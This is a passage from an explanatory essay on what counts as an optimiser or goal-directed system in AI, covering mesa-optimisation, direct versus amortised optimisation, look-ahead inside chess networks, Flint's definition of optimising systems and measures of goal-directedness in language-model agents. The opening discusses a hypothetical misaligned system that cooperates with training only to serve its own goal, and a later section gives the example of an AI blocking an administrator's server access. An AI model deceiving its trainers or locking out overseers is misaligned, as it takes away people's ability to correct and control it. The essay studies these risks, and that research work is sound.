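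People usually worry less about controllers that don't search because training seems unlikely to fill a network with memorised strategies for a goal it never rewarded. Demski replies that real controllers would not be lookup tables. A system could represent its goal separately from its world-model and combine the two by direct calculation. Training could then raise the system's score by improving its world-model while leaving a wrong goal in place. Such a system might cooperate with training only because that served its own goal, which is the deception that Hubinger and colleagues feared from systems that search.

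Ngo objected that the term "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy. Demski agreed that the definition needed narrowing and proposed excluding systems that are totally "myopic", such as a question-answering program that gives each answer without regard to its later effects, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia. He also considered a different criterion, whether a system explicitly represents its objective, with or without search. If it doesn't, he argued, one misaligned behaviour gives little reason to expect others that push in the same direction.

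This last criterion looks more useful for safety than whether a system searches, because it concerns what would make separate mistakes add up to pursuing a wrong goal. But it is hard to check, since engineers would have to find the objective among a network's millions or billions of parameters.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge made a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a post he wrote at the AI company Conjecture. Direct optimisation computes a good answer afresh for each new case. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from many past cases and their solutions, then applies it to new ones.

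In simplified form, let U(x, a) be the score of action a in situation x. A direct optimiser that meets situation x calculates

a* = the action a that makes U(x, a) as large as possible.

An amortised optimiser has a network f with parameters φ. Training adjusts φ so that, over a large set of examples, f(x) is as close as possible to a known good action for x. In a new situation x, the system only evaluates f(x) and no longer uses U.

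The name refers to spreading the computation used in training over many later decisions. Suppose a search takes 1,000 units of computation for each decision, a trained network takes 1, and training the network took a million. After about a thousand decisions, the network will have used less computation in total than the search, even counting its training.

A direct optimiser can always use extra computation at run time to search further, but the computation required grows steeply with depth. If every chess position offers 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 729 million of six. A hundredfold increase in computing power would allow an exhaustive search to look only about 1.35 moves further ahead. One pass through a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a purely amortised player gains nothing from extra time. To improve it, engineers have to use more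 computation in training, where Millidge expects the diminishing returns that researchers have measured in current generative models.

Even with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, whereas an amortised optimiser would become a perfect model of the answers in its data. Millidge applies this to a proposal sometimes made in AI safety, to ask a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data contains no such book, so a better model would more accurately imitate what people today would write if they speculated about its contents.

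He therefore expects different dangers from each kind of system. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour, so its safety depends on its reward function. An amortised system should mostly stay close to what it learned, so engineers can also make it safer by choosing its data well. Its main risk is that it generalises badly to unfamiliar cases. Millidge thinks amortised systems are probably safer overall, and that advanced AI will probably be a mixture in which amortisation dominates, though he is very unsure of this. He notes that people also mix the two, acting on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and planning when a task is new and matters enough.

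A reader pointed out that Millidge's argument about unlimited computation assumes a fixed dataset. Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning could instead use the computation to gather more experience, which could eventually include almost anything the environment allows. This is a serious objection to the idea that amortised systems stay close to familiar behaviour, since what is familiar to them can keep expanding.

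The algebraic pricing program also doesn't fit the distinction neatly. Somebody did the optimising once, when they derived the formula, and the program only applies it, as an amortised system would. Yet it gives the exact best price even for costs that nobody has tried. Millidge's pessimism about generalisation applies to mappings that a network has fitted to examples, so it would not apply to a network that happened to learn the formula itself.

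### Selection and prediction

In *Optimisation*, Douglas distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection. This distinction overlaps with Millidge's, but Douglas adds in a footnote that the predictions may be those of whoever made the object. A bottle cap therefore counts as predictive, because its designer predicted that it would hold water in, but it is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' rule.

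Douglas mostly worries about people treating a selected system as if predictions guided it. They may expect its behaviour to generalise more cleanly than it does, or see an intention where there is none. They may also underestimate how much optimisation went into it, because they see it doing so little computation now. His example is traditional food preparation, whose benefits even the cooks may not understand. People can make the same mistake about a network that produces a strong chess move in one quick pass.

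He lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates, and pointed to research on evolution strategies, a training method closer to natural selection. A language model trained this way behaved differently from one trained by gradient descent. Another commenter suggested that gradient descent does have a pool, because a randomly initialised network already contains many small circuits and training strengthens some of them. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, this was false.

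The dispute matters because, if gradient descent works differently from evolution, Douglas's claim that selected things generalise poorly needs separate evidence from trained networks.

Each kind of process can also produce the other. A commenter guessed that selection tends to create predictors when the environment is so complicated and variable that it is easier to build something that can adapt on the spot. Conversely, a programmer may predict that a genetic algorithm will find a good design and then let it select one. An art contest has several such layers. The organiser predicts that the contest will find good art, the artists try to predict what the judges will like, and the judges select.

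Someone else asked whether prediction is itself internal selection, since a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. The reply was that a predictive optimiser may well have parts that select, but it is defined by having another part that consists of beliefs about the outside world.

### One chess network, with and without tree search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the two work together. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. The search uses the policy output to guide which moves it explores and the value output to score each position it reaches. Moves with a high initial probability or good predicted results get more visits,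 and the engine plays the most-visited move.

The visit counts then become the training target for the policy output. Suppose a search makes 800 visits, of which 480 go to a knight move, 240 to a queen move and 80 to everything else. Training pushes the network towards giving those options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in that position. The network learns to produce in one pass roughly what took the search 800 visits to find, and the improved network then guides better searches.

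Engineers can also remove the tree search and have the program play the move the network gives the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The three schemes classify the two versions as follows.

| Question | Network alone | Network with tree search |
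|---|---|---|
| Does it search for options that score high on a represented objective? | Only if training has produced a search inside the network | Yes, but programmers wrote the search |
| Is it direct or amortised? | Amortised | Direct, with amortised estimates to guide it |
| Is it selective or predictive? | Shaped to reproduce the results of prediction | Guided by predictions that training shaped |

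Douglas calls AlphaZero, the system Leela's training method is based on, a "weird mix", and the table shows why. A commenter on Demski's post was similarly unsure whether AlphaGo, an earlier program of this type, counts as a mesa-searcher, because its search did not emerge from training.

The practical difference between the versions is the same under every scheme. The engine with tree search benefits from extra time because it can visit more positions, but the network alone does not. Researchers cannot use any of the schemes to tell whether the network has learned a search of its own, so they have to look inside it.

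### Experiments inside chess networks

Jenner and colleagues looked for a weaker ability, which they call look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself failed, which left about 22,500. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply.

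For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied its internal activity for one square from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. If the probability of the correct move then fell sharply, that square must have held information the network needed.

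The choice of first move depended unusually heavily on activity at the square where the third move would land. Replacing that activity in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle (excluding the changed square and the first move's destination).

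They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million similar ones, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe they trained on Leela's internal activity identified the player's move after next with 92% accuracy.

These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show that it searches, because the experiments followed only the winning line and did not test whether Leela compared that line with others. The experiments also used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and the researchers did not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

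Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares lines of play. He found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is what we would expect if the network judges each first move partly by the moves that could follow it.

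Cruz also analysed longer lines and found weak traces of the seventh move. In some puzzles, the component that carried information back from the third move also did so from the fifth, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. But the effects depended heavily on the pattern of moves and captures, and Cruz could not determine whether he was seeing planning or sophisticated pattern matching. His results are closer to search than those of Jenner and colleagues because they involve two options and their consequences, but comparing two lines falls short of generating candidates and scoring them against a represented objective.

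### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. Using filters like those of the 2024 study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

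The same three kinds of test showed look-ahead working in much the same way in the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The difference came in the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

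In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two resulting positions would have corrected nearly all of these choices. The tree search that supplies the training target would also have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the objective does not explain these errors.

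The same training gave the chess network Leela both an algorithm that finds winning moves and habits that sometimes override it. This is a problem for definitions based on what a network contains. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an internal search is enough to give a system's behaviour a coherent direction. If a language model contained a search as Leela does, an engineer who found it would still not know how often it determined what the model did.

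### Planning in other networks

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. The agent has no explicit world-model, and its designers gave it no planning algorithm. The researchers identified concepts in its internal activity that would be useful for planning and found that the agent used them to form plans for moving the boxes. When the researchers altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

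The paper claims that the agent plans, which requires more than looking ahead. It defines planning as choosing an immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions, and claims to give the first evidence of planning inside such an agent that doesn't depend only on behaviour. The experiment with altered plans shows convincingly that the plans control the agent's actions, but it doesn't by itself show how many alternatives the agent evaluated before choosing one.

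The Sokoban agent has an advantage over Leela because its recurrent network can pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Millidge argued that powerful search would be hard to fit into a network that processes each input once, through a fixed number of layers, since tree search needs repetition and branching. A commenter thought he was too confident, because nobody knows exactly what structure a direct optimiser requires. The experiments so far fit Millidge's view reasonably well, since Leela's look-ahead fades after a few moves, but they cover only two games.

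Language models can also represent words they have yet to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The model had therefore prepared a final word in advance and written the line to lead to it. Having two candidates active at once may be a sign of search, but it doesn't show that the model scored them against an objective.

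A different kind of optimisation may occur when a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Zewe's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* reports that MIT researchers found that networks resembling large language models can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them to do a new task. That would be a learning algorithm running inside a network whose parameters stay fixed. Demski calls this mesa-learning, and Millidge treats a similar finding as a possible early case of direct optimisation within one pass. If so, the objective is only to fit a line to a few examples, which gives the system no goal in the outside world.

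### Models that reason before they answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, with each pass through its network. Each pass on its own is amortised. But every token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a model that writes out its reasoning can record an intermediate result, use it, find a mistake and start again, and the fixed number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take. Millidge anticipated that direct optimisation could form across passes, and described prompting a model to reason step by step as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

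A lecture from a 2024 deep learning course on MIT OpenCourseWare lists step-by-step reasoning as a form of search, alongside best-of-n sampling and tree search. All three search for the best answer to a query without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling and tree search, an outside program generates the options and compares them. When a model reasons step by step without such a program, the tokens it writes determine whether it tries another approach, checks a step or stops.

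Developers now train models to do this well. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described using reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct final answers. The model's reasoning grew longer as training went on. This kind of training reinforces checking and backtracking when they lead to correct answers. In Millidge's terms, the model acquires an amortised habit of direct optimisation. In Douglas's terms, selection has produced something that predictions can guide.

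How much the extra computation helps depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. Sixteen attempts give a 97% chance of success. If each attempt has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, sixteen attempts give about a 0.16% chance, and the model would need nearly 7,000 for an even chance. Leela's tree search depends on its network in the same way, because the search may visit a brilliant sacrifice very few times if the policy output gives that move a tiny probability.

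The value of searching also depends on the checker. A chess program can apply the rules exactly and recognise checkmate with certainty, but a language model planning a business or writing an essay has to rely on a learned judgement of what is good. With a learned checker, more search can make the results worse, as it did in the best-of-n experiments with reward models.

Engineers can also train a model on the results of its own searches. The model writes many chains of reasoning for each problem, and the engineers keep those that reach the correct answer as training data, much as Leela's network learns from the visit counts of its own searches. A problem that once needed many attempts may then need only one. Two models can therefore use very different amounts of run-time computation to reach the same answer, because one learned in training more of what the other has to search for.

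Some safety researchers had expected training to avoid producing internal search, reasoning that search uses much more computation than rules of thumb and that training rewards efficiency. A commenter later noted the irony, given how much computation OpenAI's o-series reasoning models use. But the prediction was about search inside a network, so the success of models that search in text doesn't refute it. The amount of computation a search needs may even be a reason for a model to do it in text, where it can use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones.

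Reasoning in text weakens Millidge's reassurance that amortised systems stay close to familiar behaviour. A long series of ordinary steps can lead to an action the model would almost never produce in a single pass. Engineers who test a model with a short reasoning limit may therefore miss behaviour that appears when it can reason for longer.

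## Identifying optimisers and goals from behaviour

The chess experiments show how much work it takes to determine whether a network searches by examining its internals. Some theorists ignore the internals and define optimisation, or the pursuit of a goal, by what a system does. If they succeed, one definition will cover a thermostat, a plant and a language-model agent, and it will apply even to systems whose internals nobody understands.

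### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set towards a small set of configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A configuration is a complete physical arrangement of the system. Flint calls the large set the basin of attraction and the small one the target set.

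One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. The rule is

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The first step therefore goes from 1 to 1.004. If somebody pauses the program and changes the estimate to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference.

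Flint says that any starting number will do, but the program as written reaches 1.414 from only some of them. Every starting point between 0 and about 15.8 works. From −1 the program goes to −1.414. At 0 it stops immediately because the slope there is zero, and from 23 each step overshoots by more than the last, so the estimate grows without limit. These exceptions fit his more general point that every basin has an edge. He says that a system "dies" when it goes over the edge, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth going over the edge of its basin.

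The same terms apply to a ball rolling in a valley and to a growing tree.

| | Ball in a valley | Growing tree | Square-root program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | The ball is anywhere in the valley | There is a seed or a living tree of any size, with soil and air | A computer is running the program, with an estimate from which it converges |
| Target set | The ball is at the bottom | The tree has reached full size, in any of many shapes | The memory holds 1.41421… |
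| Disturbances it survives | A push, or a move to another spot in the valley | Loss of leaves or branches, or even a cut through the trunk | A new value for the estimate |
| Disturbances it doesn't survive | A change of shape from ball to cube | Anything that kills the tree | Damage to the instructions |
| Can a tiny change give it a new target? | No | Only if it alters the DNA in all the cells | Yes, for example by changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 |

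Flint compares optimising systems partly by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large these can be. Suppose a robot must get a ball to the bottom of a valley. It can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the ball and robot together optimise more strongly than the ball alone. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it.

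A different small change to the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target and leave it as robust as before. A thermostat is retargetable by design because it has a dial.

Robustness and retargetability can vary separately. A tree survives a great deal of disturbance but is hard to retarget, while the square-root program is easy to retarget but survives only one kind of disturbance. Flint's single definition of optimisation therefore does not provide a single scale for measuring it.

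The definition also excludes some systems. Moving one billiard ball while several are in motion changes where they all come to rest, so the table has no target that it reaches despite disturbances. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but never brings back water that has escaped, so its basin is no larger than its target set.

The definition also rules out targets chosen after the event, as in the example of the coin tosses. If the target is "these exact resting places", even a slight touch would make the billiard balls miss it. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the concept, notes that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither, but Flint accepts the ball as a weak case of optimisation.

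### Systems without a separate optimiser

Flint always considers a whole system, such as the robot, the ball and the valley together. He avoids asking which part does the optimising, because often there is no answer. In a sealed patch of ground with one tree in it, for example, no part optimises the rest. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it doesn't make this tree grow. The tree's DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cells need the roots and leaves to supply them.

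Flint uses the term duality for the degree to which a system divides into something that optimises and something that it optimises. The robot and the ball divide fairly cleanly. The division is harder for a person working to make money. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that such a person would earn nothing without a liver, and asked whether the liver is therefore an optimiser for making money. Flint replies that this is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

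This is a good answer to the puzzle, but engineers who want to make an AI system safe need to know which part to inspect or change. A commenter on the essay suggested identifying that part by saying that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimising system for the task's target set. This definition counts the robot, because without it the ball would stop at the barrier. But it also counts the liver, since adding one to a person who lacks it restores the whole money-making system.

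Retargetability is a better test here. A small change to the robot's memory can send the ball somewhere else, and a small change to a person's brain might make them pursue something other than money, but no small change to the liver would do that. Flint suggests that such changes may point towards something like the concept of an agent. *Optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, takes a related approach and reserves "optimiser" for a region of the system to which an analyst can attribute the optimisation. It applies robustness and retargetability only when there is such a region, whereas Flint also applies them to balls and trees.

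### How small a target has to be

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but doesn't say how small. The researcher Adam Shimi asked whether a system would qualify if its target set left out only one configuration in the basin. He also wondered whether the ratio of the two sizes could measure the system's strength. If the target set made up 1/1,024 of the basin, the system would score 10 bits. This is the same as Yudkowsky's measure when every configuration in the basin is equally likely.

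The ratio has the same weakness as the bit count in the printer example, since it rises with the number of possibilities an analyst includes. A commenter pointed out that including ten switches that do nothing and return to "off" at every step would raise a machine's score by 10 bits. The commenter suggested preferring the simplest description, though analysts may disagree about which description is simplest.

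Flint seems content not to set a threshold for what counts as an optimising system. He considers whether the whole universe is one, since it tends towards a state of maximum disorder. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to that state, so the target set fills nearly the whole basin. He first says that the universe doesn't qualify, then that it may be more accurate to call it an extremely weak case. His definition works well for comparing the robustness of similar systems, such as the ball with and without the robot, but less well as a yes-or-no test.

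### Whether every search qualifies

Shimi used Flint's definition to redraw Demski's distinction between selection and control. He called search "internal optimisation" and behaving as one of Flint's optimising systems "external optimisation". He claimed that anything that searches also optimises externally, though some things, such as plants, optimise externally without searching.

John Wentworth liked the division but rejected this claim. A search takes place within a world-model, and if the model is wrong, the system may not optimise anything in its surroundings, as when the courier's route planner sent the van to a closed bridge. Shimi answered that the computer itself is an optimising system, because its memory moves reliably towards holding a good route. Wentworth had already allowed for this, but called it redrawing the system's boundary. The choice of boundary matters a lot in practice,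 because a plan that never leaves the computer's memory can't deliver parcels or cause damage.

Wentworth also objected that some optimisers don't work by repeated improvement. The program that used algebra to price lamps calculated the best price directly, with no first guess to improve on. Shimi proposed taking the computer's initial state as the starting point. Wentworth replied that the starting states might then lie entirely outside the target set, whereas Flint's definition makes the target set part of the basin.

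A simpler difference between the two programs is how they respond to disturbance. The algebraic program gives the wrong price if somebody overwrites an intermediate result, because no later step corrects the error. It finds the best answer but isn't robust, so it is a counterexample to Shimi's claim if calculating an optimum counts as internal optimisation. A shopkeeper who reran the program after noticing poor sales would form an optimising system with it.

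A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* made the more general criticism that mathematicians who study changing systems already have a similar concept, the attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wider region, called its basin. Flint acknowledges the similarity. The reviewer added that "despite disturbances" is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point.

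The reviewer's main concern was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Leaving out learning is a serious limitation for AI safety, because a theory of dangerous optimisation would then have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies. Robustness partly addresses this, since the robot can deal with a barrier that nobody expected. But the definition doesn't distinguish a system that works out what to do about a new obstacle from one whose existing mechanism happens to overcome it.

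### Goals as a way to predict choices

A second approach measures how far a system pursues a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MacDermott had earlier looked for a utility-based measure of optimisation.

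The measure takes a system's policy π and a utility function U that the system might be pursuing:

MEG = the maximum, over all policies π′ in a certain set, of the average of Σ [log π′(d | s) − log(1/k)].

Here d is the option the system chooses, s is what it observes, and k is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and the average is over its behaviour under π. Each term compares how well π′ predicts a choice with how well random guessing would. The score is in nats.

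The set of policies π′ represents agents pursuing U at every level of competence. For each level of expected utility possible in the environment, it contains the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision to make, such a policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The policy chooses at random when β is zero and always chooses the best option when β is infinite.

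The paper works through the case of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and can move either way. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy that fits best also does so 80% of the time, which means that

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

This policy's average log probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

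MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than behaving randomly. One perfect choice between two options gives ln 2 nats, which doubles the odds that the system is pursuing the goal. Ten such choices multiply the odds by 1,024. Larger tasks therefore allow higher scores, as a chess program gets more bits by winning more games.

Fitting β also stops the score from depending on the arbitrary unit of utility, a problem that several utility-based measures of optimisation failed to solve. If an analyst doubles all the utilities, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. As a side effect, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. The paper suggests putting a minus sign on the score in such cases if an analyst wants to distinguish avoiding the cheese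 from seeking it.

### Testing the measure on a cliff

When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues try many utility functions and keep the one that gives the highest score. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without entering the cliff squares between them, and on 30% of moves wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff.

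One experiment tested the effect of enlarging the goal region. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats with respect to the true reward when the region was one square, but only 18.9 when it was four. More policies can succeed when the region is larger, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the score was measured against a utility function fitted to the behaviour instead, it hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked determined to reach only those squares.

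The one-square result also shows a limit of the fitting method. A search over all utility functions should score at least as high as the true reward, but it scored only 34.3, against 37.8 for the true reward. The researchers warn that their algorithm gives a lower bound when it represents utility with a neural network, as it does here.

They also prove a result that could help detect long-term goals. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG with respect to the intermediate outcome, using the best utility function for each, is at least as high as its MEG with respect to the later one. An investigator who suspects a plan for next week can therefore look for signs of it in the system's effects tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's variables include every route by which the system could affect next week.

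The results still depend on which variables the analyst measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would be almost useless. An analyst who leaves out the variable a system is optimising may get a score near zero. MEG also describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. In mazes where every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things can get identical scores for both goals.

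### Separating ability from its use

A low MEG can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at doing so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

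Each result is an average. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly.

Two imaginary mice show how this differs from MEG. The first always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose picks the correct side only 80% of the time. The second has a perfect sense of smell but wanders at random on 40% of its trials. Both reach the cheese 80% of the time, so an analyst who records only the cheese's position and the mouse's move gives each a MEG of 0.19. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, the first mouse scores 1 and the second scores 0.6. To tell the mice apart, the analyst must also record what each one smelled, which would raise the first mouse's MEG to 0.69 and leave the second's at 0.19.

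The researchers obtained this kind of information by testing models on parts of a task separately. They used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

To estimate what a model could achieve, they first asked it only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed highest. Suppose a random pair of blocks averages 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averages 17 and the model averages 16. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

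A second task gave the block heights and asked for two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers. During this task, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task combined all the earlier ones. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

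Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

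The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and this order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what its measured abilities allowed.

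The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model also takes shortcuts when it only has to measure a block, the test underestimates its ability and makes it look more goal-directed than it is. Models may also skip measurements because developers trained them to finish quickly and keep their answers short, in which case they may be pursuing a different objective from the one in the prompt. The models tested are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

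### Judging an agent by its own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to establish what an agent, GPT-OSS-20B, believed as it moved through grids. It also compared the model's moves with the best possible moves on grids of different sizes. The model made a best move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as always moving right.

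When a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress.

They then trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity and checked the model's moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

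This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the effect. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by coincidence. Altering the model's internal activity in single layers did not reliably change its choices, so the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the map they decoded.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

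Rajcic and Søgaard object to measurement altogether. They argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They support this with variations on the mouse story.

In the first example, the maze contains no cheese. The mouse's choices can't affect whether it gets any, so trying to get cheese looks the same as wandering at random, and MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score here, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But a score of zero means only that the maze provides no evidence of goal pursuit. This is correct, because an observer can't test whether a mouse likes cheese in a maze without any.

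A similar case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. If all that matters is ending up in the hole, every policy has the same expected utility and MEG is again zero. Everitt and colleagues' method handles such cases worse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might handle them better because it takes account of limited abilities. The best result and the random result are the same, so the method's formula divides zero by zero.

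Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, an AI system that blocks an administrator's access to a server might be protecting itself from changes or trying to finish a task without interruption. MEG gives the same score to any two goals that predict the same choices in the situations tested. In CliffWorld, for example, the fitted utility function represented the agent as pursuing only the nearest squares, although the reward covered four.

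Further tests can settle some of these questions. For example, the CliffWorld researchers could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent went to the others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result requires strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal perfectly in every environment. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that inferring goals from behaviour has strict limits when an agent's world-model differs from the real environment or when circumstances change, both of which are true for language-model agents.

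The last case adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the diagrams MEG is based on describe a single agent, and that the calculations for several agents quickly become impractical.

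An analyst can still calculate a score for one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. The score applies only when the mouse faces that rival, and it may change if the rival learns.

| Case | MEG | Everitt and colleagues' ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese, or a black hole | Zero, meaning no evidence | Undefined |
| Broad or narrow goal | Distinguishes only goals that predict different choices in the tests | Takes the goal from the prompt, so it misses others |
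| Two mice | Works if the second mouse's policy stays fixed | Works under the same condition |

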